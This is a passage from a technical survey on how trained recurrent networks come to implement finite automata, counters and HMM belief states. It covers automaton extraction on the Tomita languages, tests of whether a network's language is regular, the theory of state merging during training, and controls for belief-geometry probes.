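| Tomita 6 | the number of a's minus the number of b's is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| Tomita 7 | some b's, then a's, then b's, then a's, where any run may be empty | 5 |

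In Tomita 4, three of the states record whether the string so far ends in zero, one or two a's. The fourth is a reject state, which the automaton enters at the first aaa and never leaves. In Tomita 5, the four states record whether the number of a's and the number of b's are each odd or even. On the string abba, the automaton starts with both counts even. After the first a, only the count of a's is odd. After the first b, both counts are odd. The second b makes the count of b's even again, and the final a makes both even, so the automaton accepts. Some papers leave out the reject state, which lowers the number of states by one for every language except Tomita 5 and 6.

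In all seven languages, as in parity, a single early symbol can determine the correct answer, so recency clustering cannot explain how a network stays accurate on very long strings.

### Dividing the state space into regions

In a second-order recurrent network, each input symbol has its own recurrent weight matrix, whereas in an Elman network it only adds its own constants. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted automata from trained networks of this kind. In outline, the procedure has five steps:

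1. Divide the range of each unit into intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into regions.
2. Start from the network's initial hidden state, feed in each symbol, and record which region the network enters.
3. Do the same from every newly reached region until no new ones appear.
4. Mark a region as accepting if the readout accepts there.
5. Merge equivalent regions with a standard minimisation algorithm.

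The grid has a finite number of regions, so the search always ends and returns an automaton, whether or not the network behaves like one. According to Blair and Pollack, Giles and colleagues used coarse grids because they wanted an automaton that classified the training strings correctly, even if it did not match the network exactly. Casey later proved that a fine enough grid recovers the right automaton when the network robustly implements one.

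Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, trained networks that correctly recognized strings of any length when the training examples were enough to determine the language. Giles and colleagues (1991), in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, reported that the extracted grammar often classified unseen strings better than the network it came from. This is useful for someone who wants the language's grammar, but it counts against the extracted grammar as a description of the network, because the grammar fails to predict the network's errors.

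### Queries and counterexamples

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published a method in 2018 that builds the automaton by testing strings on the network. It adapts L*, an older algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. In a membership query, the algorithm submits a string, and the network accepts or rejects it as a member of the language. In an equivalence query, the algorithm submits a proposed automaton and must receive either confirmation that it is correct or a counterexample.

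Tomita 2 shows how this works. Suppose the network accepts the empty string and ab but rejects a, b and aa. The algorithm's first proposal has two states, one for the accepted strings and one for the rejected ones. This automaton accepts bb, because it treats b like a, and adding b to a gives an accepted string. The network rejects bb, so bb is a counterexample. The algorithm now separates a from b by what happens when another b follows:

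| String so far | Does the network accept it? | Does it accept it with b added? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| a | no | yes |
| b | no | no |

The three different rows are the three states of the minimal automaton. The algorithm found them by comparing responses to possible continuations, which is how an information-processing state is defined. It did not use distances between hidden states.

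Equivalence queries are harder, because nobody can compare the network and the automaton on every string. Weiss (2021) classifies the 2018 method as L* with iterative quantisation, where quantisation means dividing the hidden states into regions. The method starts with a coarse division and follows it in parallel with the proposed automaton. When the two disagree, the network may classify some string differently from the automaton, which provides a counterexample. Otherwise, a region contains hidden states that behave differently, and the method splits that region. Extraction ends when the method finds no more disagreements.

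Merrill and Tsilivis report that this method extracted faithful automata for all seven Tomita languages. They point out that equivalence queries can require a lot of computation, and they designed their own method to avoid them.

### Merging the states of a tree

The method of Merrill and Tsilivis starts with an automaton that has memorised a sample of strings, and then shrinks it:

1. Run the trained network on a few hundred short strings.
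2. Build a tree with one state for every beginning of every string. Label each state "accept" or "reject" according to the network's output, and store the network's hidden state with it.
3. Merge two states if they have the same label and the cosine similarity of their hidden states is above 1 − κ. The merged state keeps the arrows of both.
4. Minimise the result.

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For Tomita 2, the tree has separate states for the empty string and for ab. Merging them creates a loop, so the automaton accepts ababab even if the sample didn't include it.

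The value of κ determines how many states the method merges. At κ = 0.5, the method merged so many states for Tomita 2 that the resulting automaton accepted only the empty string. Most of the experiments used κ = 0.01, which requires a similarity above 0.99 for two states to merge. In a network of 100 tanh units whose values are all −1 or 1, changing the sign of one unit lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.98, so this setting merges two such hidden states only if every unit matches.

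Merrill and Tsilivis tested the method on Elman networks with 100 tanh units, each trained on 100,000 strings of length 100. They built the trees from 300 strings of length 10, then measured how often the automaton and the network agreed on 1,000 new strings of length 0 to 50. Agreement was 100% for Tomita 1 to 6. For Tomita 7 it averaged 99.6%, and the method found the exact automaton in three of five runs. A k-means method with 20 clusters also scored 100% on the first six languages but 57% on Tomita 7, close to chance.

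These scores can't show whether the method would reproduce a network's mistakes. Merrill and Tsilivis first checked that every network was 100% accurate, so an automaton that agreed with the network also agreed with the language.

### What a matching automaton leaves open

A match in outputs shows what a network computes but not how it does so. For example, every network that recognizes Tomita 5 perfectly has the same minimal automaton, with four states. One network could track the parity of the a's in one unit and the parity of the b's in another, while a second could represent the four combinations with four unrelated patterns spread over all its units. A perfect extraction would give the same four states for both, even though removing one unit would have very different effects in the two networks.

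Further training can simplify a network's hidden states without changing its answers. Merrill and Tsilivis compared a Tomita 6 network after 2 passes through the training data with the same network after 20. Its accuracy was 100% both times, but their method needed far fewer strings to extract the correct automaton from the later version. For Tomita 1 to 6, the number of states in the extracted automaton before minimisation also tended to fall during the extra training, although it sometimes jumped. One explanation they offer is that growing weights push tanh units towards −1 and 1, and a network whose units take only those two values has finitely many hidden states.

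A network can also classify sequences more or less accurately than the automaton extracted from it. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, cite *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, in which the extracted rules classified longer sequences more accurately than the networks did. The automaton before minimisation is better evidence of the network's mechanism than the minimised one, because its states still correspond to regions of the hidden-state space. An analyst still has to check that the network moves between those regions as the automaton's transitions indicate, and that small errors don't build up over successive steps.

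### Testing whether a network's language is regular

Extraction by regions returns an automaton even when no finite automaton matches the network. Blair and Pollack therefore tested whether the language a trained network recognizes is regular. They used second-order networks with only two hidden units and 17 parameters, so they could map the whole space of hidden states. They trained the networks on Tomita's original examples, 15 to 24 strings per language.

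The test starts with the two regions that the readout defines, accept and reject. It splits each region according to which regions the two symbols lead to, then repeats this with the new regions. After k rounds, two hidden states share a region only if the network accepts the same continuations of up to k symbols from both. The splitting stops if, for each region and symbol, all states in the region move to the same region. Blair and Pollack prove that the resulting automaton then matches the network exactly. If the language the network accepts isn't regular, the splitting never stops.

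A computer has to run the test on a finite grid, where the test always stops. Blair and Pollack therefore ran it on two grids of different resolutions and compared the sizes of the largest automata. A size that stays the same suggests a regular language, while one that grows with the resolution suggests a non-regular language.

| Network | States on a 200 × 200 grid | States on a 500 × 500 grid | Tomita's minimum |
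|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tomita 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| Tomita 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| Tomita 4, after 200 epochs | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| Tomita 4, after 400 epochs | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tomita 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| Tomita 6, after 200 epochs | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| Tomita 6, after 600 epochs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tomita 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

Every network in the table classified all its training strings correctly, but the networks for Tomita 2, 3 and 7 still appeared to recognize non-regular languages after 10,000 epochs. A small set of strings is compatible with infinitely many languages, and Blair and Pollack suggest that a language simple for an automaton may not be simple for a network. They expected that more complete training data might prevent networks from learning non-regular languages.

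The test result for the Tomita 4 network changed abruptly. At epoch 371, the network had learned the training strings, but the test gave an automaton with 2,564 states. One epoch later, the test gave Tomita's four-state automaton, although the weights had moved a total distance of only 0.004.

The Tomita 5 network's hidden states look like scattered points with no obvious clusters, yet the finer grid produced a seven-state automaton. Blair and Pollack conclude that the network's language is regular and that the coarser grid missed this. If they are right, a network can implement an automaton without having visible clusters, but the evidence is weaker than for Tomita 1, 4 and 6 because the two grids disagree. The method is also limited to tiny networks, since a grid with 500 points per unit has 250,000 points for two units and about 10²⁷ for ten.

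### Stable clusters from training with noise

Trained networks often become less accurate on long strings. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, attribute this to unstable representations of the automaton's states. Christian Oliva and Luis Lago-Fernández tested this stability directly in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), using specially trained Elman networks with 20 tanh units.

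During training, Oliva and Lago-Fernández added random noise to the input of each tanh function and used an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of the weights to the training loss and so pushes unneeded weights towards zero. Near an input of 0, tanh has a slope of 1 and passes the noise on in full. At an input of 3, its slope is about 0.01, so small fluctuations almost disappear. The noise therefore favours outputs near −1 or 1, where a unit is more reliable. They multiplied the noise by the unit's previous value so that it would not disturb units whose output the penalty had already pushed to zero.

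The networks trained on the seven Tomita languages, two other regular languages, and addition in base 2 and base 4 all reached 100% accuracy on both training and validation data. In the Tomita 3 network, only 4 of the 20 units remained active, and their values were almost exactly −1 or 1. Their activation patterns formed 8 clusters, which minimisation reduced to 5 states. From each cluster, a given symbol always led to the same next cluster, so the automaton's transitions matched actual changes in the hidden state.

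The base 4 addition network had 6 active units and 14 clusters. Only one unit fed back into the recurrent layer. The carry is the only information this task requires from one digit to the next, so Oliva and Lago-Fernández presume that this unit stores it. The weights support that interpretation, but the researchers did not test it by changing the unit and checking the next digit.

The stability test ran 20 networks per problem on 100 strings of a million symbols each, after training on strings of at most 100 symbols. The networks kept 100% accuracy on Tomita 3 and on a language whose strings start with b and end with a. A standard LSTM began to fail at around 300,000 symbols on Tomita 3, and much earlier on the other language, where the network has to remember the first symbol indefinitely.

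In another test, they started a network's hidden state in one of its clusters, added random noise, and fed in more symbols. Within a few steps, the state returned to the centre of the correct cluster for the symbols read. In Kolen's hand-built network, by contrast, nearby states moved apart. An untrained network with small weights pulls all states together, whereas the trained networks pull nearby states together but keep different clusters apart, which lets them store information indefinitely. The largest noise level was 0.2, while two clusters differ by about 2 in at least one active unit, so the test shows recovery from fairly small errors.

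The results show that a recurrent network can work like a finite automaton, but not that ordinary training produces one that does. In a network trained without noise, a typical unit took values across the whole range from −1 to 1. The comparison with an LSTM changes both the architecture and the noise. Testing an Elman network with the same penalty but no noise on the same million-symbol strings would show more clearly what the noise contributed.

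### Comparing clusters with the true states

Muškardin and colleagues tested the clustering hypothesis on a much larger set of networks, without special noise. They trained 1,416 Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs on 59 regular languages, including Tomita 3, 5 and 7 and the languages of 54 randomly generated automata with up to 12 states. They kept the 1,350 networks that were at least 80% accurate. For LSTMs, they analysed the hidden state and the cell state together.

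They labelled each hidden state with the state of the true automaton, clustered the hidden states without using the labels, and then checked whether each cluster contained only one label. Their measure, ambiguity, is the entropy of the labels in a cluster:

```
ambiguity of cluster k = − Σ p(q|k) · log p(q|k)     (logarithm in base |Q|)
```

Here p(q|k) is the share of points in cluster k that belong to true state q, and |Q| is the number of true states. The ambiguity is 0 if all the points in the cluster belong to the same state and 1 if every state is equally common. With four states, a cluster with 90% of its points from one state and 10% from another has an ambiguity of 0.23. The overall score is the average ambiguity of the clusters, weighted by size, and a clustering is perfect if its score is 0.

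The results for k-means depended heavily on the number of clusters, where n is the number of true states:

| Number of clusters | Networks with a perfect clustering | Share of 1,350 | Average ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 49 | 4% | 0.395 |
| 2n | 209 | 15% | 0.200 |
| 4n | 432 | 32% | 0.068 |
| 6n | 629 | 47% | 0.032 |
| 8n | 783 | 58% | 0.018 |

Running k-means with exactly as many clusters as the language has states would almost always have given a wrong answer. One reason is that a hidden state also carries information about the latest symbol. Muškardin and colleagues show how to build an Elman network by hand for any finite automaton, with one cluster for every combination of state and symbol. With this construction, a language with n states and six symbols needs 6n clusters. The automata they built from perfect clusterings of trained networks also had more states than necessary,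 and minimisation reduced them to the correct automata.

Even 8n clusters failed in 42% of the networks, and the worst case had an ambiguity of 0.67. Other clustering methods did not easily solve this. Mean shift, which finds peaks in the density of points, was perfect for 1,331 networks at its finest setting, but it used an average of 391 clusters for about 2,500 points. Clusters that small are almost certain to be pure, and they simplify the network very little.

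The true states were easier to find with a classifier trained on their labels. Logistic regression, which separates classes with flat boundaries, perfectly separated the recorded hidden states by true state in 91% of the networks. In many networks, then, the states were linearly separable but did not form the compact clusters that k-means is designed to find. GRUs gave the cleanest clusters and Elman networks with ReLU units the least clean, perhaps because ReLU has no upper limit where hidden states would collect.

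The starting weights also mattered. Muškardin and colleagues added noise to the weights of their hand-built networks and trained them again. Of the 95 networks that reached 100% accuracy, 90 (95%) had a perfect clustering at 6n, compared with 47% for networks that started from random weights. This comparison excludes every network that made errors.

The study has no full set of untrained controls, but it did track ambiguity during training. Ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations of −0.87 for an Elman network, −0.96 for an LSTM and −0.90 for a GRU. This suggests that training improved the match between clusters and states. It is unclear how much of the final match clustering by recent symbols would have produced anyway, especially for random automata, where the last few symbols often determine the state.

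### How an automaton forms during training

Van Rossem and Saxe studied why training would produce an automaton, using the streaming parity task that the hand-built two-unit network solved. They trained an Elman network with 100 ReLU units on all sequences of up to 10 symbols, starting from small random weights, without noise or a penalty.

At each epoch, they extracted an automaton by recording the hidden state after every training sequence. They merged two hidden states if the distance between them was below 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden states, and added a transition for each input symbol. They applied a standard minimisation only afterwards, so the first automaton still reflected how the hidden states were organised.

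This automaton developed in three stages. At first it had few states and random outputs, because small weights gave most sequences nearly the same hidden state. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each sequence. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. The error dropped suddenly on sequences of every length tested when this merging made the automaton finite. The trained network remained accurate on sequences of 10,000 symbols. Its automaton had far more than two states, but minimisation reduced it to the two-state parity automaton.

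A finite automaton generalizes here because longer sequences only reuse the arrows that short ones follow. If every state of the automaton occurs after some sequence of at most nine symbols, then every arrow is followed in some sequence of at most ten, and training has made the outputs for all such sequences correct. The outputs for longer sequences are therefore correct too. This argument treats merged hidden states as identical, although they may differ slightly. Those differences could grow in a network like Kolen's, so the test on 10,000 symbols is important evidence that they did not.

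### The theory of merging

The theory concerns two input sequences that have nearby hidden states and should lead to the same outputs. If the network already gets one of them right, moving the other's hidden state towards that one also moves its output towards the correct answer, because the readout is continuous. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to lower the error, can therefore bring the two states together even though the loss has no term for merging them.

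To make this precise, van Rossem and Saxe replace the network with two freely movable hidden states and smooth maps from those states to the outputs. They approximate the maps as linear near the two states and solve for the squared distance D at the end of training:

```
D(end) = A/2 + √( A²/4 + B² )

A  = D(start) − r N · [ average squared output difference at the start / D(start) ]
B² = r N · [ average squared difference between the correct outputs ]
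```

N is the number of continuations the training data contain for the two sequences, and r is how fast training moves the hidden states relative to how fast it changes the output maps. If the correct outputs differ for any of these continuations, B² is positive and the two states stay apart. If the correct outputs always agree, B is zero, and D(end) equals A when A is positive and zero when A is negative. The states therefore merge only if the correct outputs agree on every continuation in the training data and A is negative.

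Whether A is negative depends partly on the initial weights. Let G be the average factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks the distance between hidden states. Longer sequences then start closer together, and the condition becomes approximately:

```
C < N · G^(n − m),   with G < 1
```

C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture, m is the length of the shorter of the two sequences, and n is the length of their shortest continuation. In the parity data, n is 0 because the network gives an output immediately. With G = 0.5, each extra symbol in the shorter sequence halves the number of continuations needed for a merger, so the contraction that causes recency clustering before training helps an automaton form later.

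Van Rossem and Saxe tested three predictions of this theory. One is that two sequences should merge only if they have the same correct outputs on all continuations, and all 103,460 pairs that merged met this condition. This test is weak because merged states give the same output, so a network that classifies its training sequences correctly can merge two of them only if they have the same parity.

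As the theory predicts, pairs began to merge only when the shorter sequence passed a certain length. Some pairs above that length still failed to merge, possibly because their hidden states never came close together. This explains why the final automaton has redundant states. The network needs enough mergers to make the automaton finite, but after that nothing forces the remaining equivalent states to merge.

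The last prediction is that an automaton should form only with enough data and small enough initial weights. Van Rossem and Saxe varied both and found a sharp boundary between networks that classified sequences of 100 symbols perfectly and networks that performed at chance on them, even though all the networks had learned the training set. Perfect training accuracy therefore does not show that a network has formed an automaton, and neither does good accuracy on new sequences of the same length.

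The simple model doesn't explain why the automaton first grows into a tree, because in that model the hidden states of an agreeing pair only move closer together. A more detailed model with nine variables allows them to move apart first if training moves one faster than the other. The hidden states of longer sequences should move faster because those sequences pass through the recurrent weights more times. In the experiment, pairs with a larger difference in length did separate more often before merging. The average distance between all hidden states never fell during training, so the mergers were not a side effect of an overall contraction.

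The same pattern appeared with tanh units and with random automata of up to seven states. It also fits the falling state counts that Merrill and Tsilivis had earlier found during extra training, and the sudden change in Blair and Pollack's older Tomita 4 network. The comparison with Blair and Pollack is loose, because the theory assumes a network flexible enough to move its hidden states freely, and their two-unit network is not that flexible. The theory also leaves out noise, regularisation such as the L1 penalty, and interactions between distant hidden states, so it explains how an automaton can form from gradient descent alone but doesn't rule out other ways one could form.

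## Networks trained to count or to track probabilities

Some tasks require infinitely many internal states. No finite automaton can recognize the language aⁿbⁿ, which consists of ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, because none can count arbitrarily high. The natural solution is to keep a running count, which a network can store in its real-valued hidden state. Predicting a random process can also require tracking a running quantity, because the best prediction may depend on a probability that takes infinitely many values.

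Theory can often describe exactly the quantity a network should track. A match between theory and the network is better evidence if researchers specified the expected pattern before examining the network, and if a memory of recent symbols alone could not have produced the same pattern.

### Counting by contraction and expansion

In 1995, Wiles and Elman trained Elman networks with two sigmoid units to predict the next symbol in a stream of aⁿbⁿ strings. The arrival of the first b is unpredictable, but after it, the network should predict every remaining b and then the a that starts the next string. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén explain the most common solution, drawing on a later analysis by Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman.

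Each symbol's map has a fixed point, a hidden state that the map leaves unchanged. In one trained network, the map for *a* has a fixed point at (0.44, 0.03) that attracts nearby states. Along the main direction, each *a* multiplies the state's distance from this point by 0.775 and moves the state to the opposite side of it. The first *b* then moves the state close to the fixed point of the map for *b*, at (0.05, 0.41), which repels nearby states. Each further *b* multiplies the distance from that point by about 1.36, again switching sides, until the state crosses the boundary where the readout changes its prediction from *b* to *a*.

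If the jump between the two fixed points preserves the distance, and d is the distance at the start, the arithmetic is roughly:

```
after n a's:             distance = d · 0.775^n
after n a's and k b's:   distance = d · 0.775^n · 1.36^k
```

If the expansion factor were exactly 1/0.775, or about 1.29, the distance would return to d after n b's for every n. It would then cross a boundary set slightly below d at the last b of every string. The two factors actually multiply to 1.05 rather than 1, so the match is approximate, and the factors are accurate only near the fixed points.

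The networks trained on strings with n from 1 to 11. Many also predicted strings with n = 12 and 13 correctly, and one reached n = 18. A memory of recent symbols can't explain this, because the last 18 symbols of that longest string are all b's and don't indicate where it ends. An untrained network with small weights already contracts in response to every symbol, so it has the half of the mechanism that handles a's, but the repelling fixed point has to come from training.

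It is also the hardest part to learn. The map for b changes from attracting to repelling when its multiplier passes −1, and a good counter needs weights close to that boundary on both sides. Wiles and colleagues explain that the training gradient becomes erratic there, so networks repeatedly find the solution and lose it. A hill-climbing method, which kept a weight change only if it improved the predictions, was more stable. One network trained this way jumped from n = 42 to n = 49.

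For aⁿbⁿ, researchers identified the two fixed points after training, so they discovered the pattern rather than confirming a prediction. The language aⁿbⁿcⁿ comes closer to a test. While reading the b's, the network has to count down from the a's and count up for the c's, so the map for b should expand in one direction and contract in another. It did so in a two-unit second-order network. The contraction for a (0.725) and the expansion for b (1.42) had a product of 1.03, and the contraction for b (0.762) and the expansion for c (1.34) had a product of 1.02. Wiles and colleagues found similar reciprocal pairs across many runs.

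This kind of counter depends on precision. At a contraction of 0.775 per symbol, the distance that stores the count falls to 1% of its starting value after 18 a's and to about four millionths after 49. In 32-bit arithmetic it would be lost in fewer than 100 steps, and noise would hide it much sooner. Wiles and colleagues accept that a network with finite precision is strictly a finite automaton, and that 100 states would describe the one that reached n = 49. They still prefer to describe it as a counter, because an automaton built from the training strings would have no states for longer ones. The network's jump from 42 to 49 supports describing it as a counter.

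### Counting in an LSTM cell

An LSTM can count without squeezing the number into an ever smaller distance. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, show how to do it with saturated gates, whose inputs are so large that their outputs sit almost at 0 or 1. With the input and forget gates at 1, the cell state update becomes addition:

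```
c(t) = c(t−1) + g(t)      g(t) ≈ +1 for a,  −1 for b
```

Setting both gates to 0 resets the cell. Training can find these settings fairly easily because large weights of many sizes saturate a gate.

The table follows one cell through aaabbb with its output gate open. The last column shows Weiss and colleagues' example of a slightly inaccurate counter, which adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b.

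| Symbol | Exact cell state | Hidden state, tanh(c) | Inaccurate cell state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| a | 2 | 0.96 | 1.98 |
| a | 3 | 0.995 | 2.97 |
| b | 2 | 0.96 | 1.99 |
| b | 1 | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

The hidden state barely distinguishes a count of 2 from a count of 3, but it clearly shows whether the count is zero. Recognizing aⁿbⁿ also requires a small finite-state component that rejects any a after a b, because abab ends with a count of zero too.

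A GRU can't count in this way because its hidden state, a weighted average of the old state and a tanh candidate, always stays between −1 and 1. The two weights also add up to 1, so a unit that keeps all of its old value can't add anything to it. A unit could instead shrink its value a little at every symbol, as the two-unit networks did, but this requires exact gate values between 0 and 1 and soon runs out of precision. A 32-bit LSTM cell can count exactly in steps of 1 to more than 16 million. Elman networks with ReLU units can also count, using one unit for additions and another for subtractions.

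Weiss and colleagues then trained LSTMs and GRUs with 10 units to recognize two languages:

| Language | Largest n in training | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 100 | accurate up to n = 256 | accepts one b too many when n is above 38 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 50 | accurate up to n = 100 | already accepts a⁹b¹⁰c¹² |

Above n = 256, the LSTM rejected aⁿbⁿ and accepted strings with one extra b. The inaccurate counter explains this type of error. It gains 0.01 for every pair of a and b, so at n = 50 it ends at 0.5. An extra b would take it to −0.48, which is closer to zero. If the trained network's readout also switches at half a count, its mismatch was about 0.002 per pair.

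On random strings close to the correct ones, the LSTM scored 100% for aⁿbⁿ and 98.6% for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, while the GRU scored 87.0% and 86.9%. The test varied the length of each block by up to two symbols in either direction. If all five offsets were equally likely, only 20% of the strings for the first language and 4% for the second were valid, so a network that rejected every string would score 80% and 96%. The range of n over which each network works is therefore more informative than these percentages. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) reports separate experiments in which the GRU also counted less well than the LSTM.

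Weiss and colleagues could predict a counting pattern from the LSTM's equations before plotting any trained network. When they fed the LSTM trained on aⁿbⁿ 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's, its cell states clearly showed counting, even though it misclassified the string. The LSTM trained on aⁿbⁿcⁿ had two counting cells. The GRUs' hidden states showed no comparably clear pattern.

However, the experiment had no untrained control, and an LSTM with a large forget-gate bias adds up its inputs even before training. A steady rise during the a's is therefore weak evidence of learning. Training still has to make the steps up and down equal and make the readout respond at zero. The errors beyond n = 256 are better evidence that the network uses its counter, because the drift in the count predicts which wrong strings it will accept. A direct test would add one step to the cell partway through a string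 and check whether the network then requires one more b.

### Belief states

A hidden Markov model, or HMM, is a random process with a hidden state that changes over time and influences which symbol appears at each step. An observer sees only the symbols. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given all the symbols so far.

In a constructed example, a process has two hidden states, A and B. State A emits a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2, and state B does the reverse. After each symbol, the process switches states with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays where it is. At the start, an observer assigns each state a probability of 0.5.

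Suppose the first symbol is 1. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the chance of that symbol, giving 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for B. Dividing by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2. The process may then switch, so the probability of being in A for the next symbol is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Continuing with 1 and 0 gives:

| Symbol | Belief in A before | After Bayes' rule | After a possible switch |
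|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.740 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.919 | 0.835 |
| 0 | 0.835 | 0.559 | 0.547 |

For any HMM, a single formula combines the two steps. Here η is the belief as a row vector, and the matrix T(x) contains the probability of emitting x and moving from each state to each other state:

```
new η = η T(x) / ( sum of the entries of η T(x) )
```

If two histories lead to the same belief state, every possible future has the same probability after either one. A belief state therefore serves as an information-processing state for random sequences, and even a two-state model can have infinitely many belief states.

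An observer's starting belief matters less as the observer reads more symbols. Suppose two observers of the example start with beliefs in A of 0.9 and 0.1, and both read 1, 1, 1. The gap between their beliefs shrinks from 0.80 to 0.53, 0.23 and 0.07. Recent symbols therefore determine most of the belief, just as they determine most of the hidden state of an untrained contracting network, so a fractal of beliefs found in a trained network still needs to be compared with an untrained control.

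### Belief geometry and its controls

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) first looked for this structure in transformers. It used the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three symbols. The beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and a linear regression found that fractal in a two-dimensional part of the network's 64-dimensional activations.

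Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, extended the test to Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs. Each network had four layers of 64 units and learned to predict the next symbol in sequences of eight symbols. The researchers calculated the correct belief after every possible sequence from the process itself, then fitted a linear map from the activations to those beliefs. The expected geometry was therefore fixed in advance, but the regression determined how the activations were projected onto it.

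Besides Mess3, they used processes that no finite HMM can generate. Short vectors still describe the beliefs, and the same kind of update applies, but the entries need not be probabilities of hidden states. The names "quantum" and "post-quantum" refer to the type of memory that could generate the sequences. The networks and the strings of symbols they train on are ordinary.

The regression fitted the correct beliefs well for every trained recurrent architecture on every process, but poorly for networks with random initial weights. On the Bloch Walk, one of the quantum processes, the LSTM's error fell by more than 80% from its untrained level within the first 20 to 40 epochs. This is good evidence that training changed the hidden states. But Riechers and colleagues used only one random seed, so the results don't show how much trained or untrained networks vary between seeds.

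The researchers also compared the correct beliefs with those of a model that remembers only the last three symbols. They measured the angle between every pair of beliefs and checked how well the decoded beliefs reproduced these angles. R², the share of variation explained, was between 0.99 and 1.00 for the correct beliefs and between 0.36 and 0.88 for the three-symbol model, depending on the process and network. The networks therefore didn't simply store the last three symbols as separate categories. A longer memory that fades gradually is harder to exclude. A memory of eight symbols holds the whole of an eight-symbol sequence, so only the untrained control can distinguish a learned belief from a raw record of the input.

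Good next-symbol prediction might also explain some of the fits. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out that Mess3's beliefs and next-symbol probabilities are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe can distinguish them. The matrices for the Bloch Walk imply the same for that process, whose next-symbol probabilities all stay between about 0.18 and 0.32. Over that range, the logarithm of a probability is almost a linear function of the probability. The network's readout computes log-probabilities linearly from its last layer, so any network that predicts this process well must represent the belief almost linearly in that layer. The fit is real, but it shows little beyond the network having learned the task.

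A process called FRDN avoids this problem. It has two symbols, so its next-symbol distribution is a single number, but describing its belief takes three. A network that fits the whole belief must hold information about symbols beyond the next one. But every *a* resets the belief to the same value, so the belief depends only on the number of *b*'s since the last *a*. Sequences of up to eight symbols can produce at most 16 different beliefs, which makes this a fairly narrow test.

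The process called Moon gives the clearest contrast with recency. Its matrices imply that, after the most recent a, the belief depends on one running total:

```
s = (number of b's) − 0.69 · (number of c's)
```

The order of the b's and c's does not affect the belief, so the ideal predictor for Moon is a counter with a reset. An LSTM cell can implement this by adding 1 for b, subtracting 0.69 for c and resetting to 0 at a. The sequences abbc and acbb lead to the same belief, but a network organised by recent symbols would separate them because they end differently. The LSTM's near-perfect fit shows that a linear map can place such pairs together. Nobody has shown that the LSTM uses a counter cell, and the rest of its hidden state may still record the order.

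Hidden states can contain much more than the quantity that theory predicts. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) tested 60 LSTMs and GRUs with 16 to 256 units on walks across a grid. The useful summary of a walk was its position divided by the number of steps, together with the logarithm of that number. It took regressions in both directions, from hidden state to summary and from summary to hidden state, to show that the summary lay inside a strictly larger subspace, with variation that the summary did not explain.

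Training on tasks other than next-symbol prediction can also produce beliefs. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, a recurrent network learned only to estimate future reward from incomplete observations. Its hidden states encoded information about the beliefs, but only when the network had enough capacity.

### Networks that generate the output of a hidden Markov model

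A network can also imitate an HMM without tracking an observer's beliefs. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained Elman networks with ReLU units to generate HMM output from random noise. The networks received no symbols as input, so they had no observations to infer a hidden state from.

At every step, the network received a vector of Gaussian noise and produced probabilities for three symbols, from which one was sampled. A random process has no single correct output sequence, so the researchers trained the network on batches of sequences with a loss called the Sinkhorn divergence. This loss pairs generated sequences with target sequences, allowing partial matches, so that the total distance between partners is small, and training reduces that distance. The targets included chains of two to five hidden states,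 a fully connected model with three states, and a ring of four states. The main analysis used networks with 150 units and 100 noise inputs.

The simplest target has two hidden states and a 5% chance of switching at each step. One state almost always emits symbol 1, and the other symbol 3. A natural guess is that a trained network would have one attracting fixed point for each hidden state, and that noise would occasionally push the network from one point to the other.

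Torre and colleagues found that, without noise, every network settled at a single fixed point, whichever HMM it imitated. With noise, the two-state network's hidden state travelled around a closed loop in one direction. It moved slowly through two regions, one for each common symbol, and quickly between them. The loop's size grew in proportion to the variance of the noise.

The researchers divided the loop by how long the network took to change its most likely symbol. This took more than 8 steps on average in the slow clusters, 2 to 8 in the "kick-zones" at their edges, and fewer than 2 in the transitions. They then restarted the network from the same point with different noise. Trajectories that began in a cluster spread apart, while those that began in a transition stayed together. Noise therefore affects when the network switches but has little influence on its path once a switch has begun.

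For chains with more hidden states, the networks represented the finer gradations by changing the angle between the readout and the plane of the loop, not by adding slow regions. Counting clusters in the network trained on a five-state chain would therefore not have given five. Networks trained on fully connected and ring-shaped HMMs developed several loops that joined pairs of slow regions.

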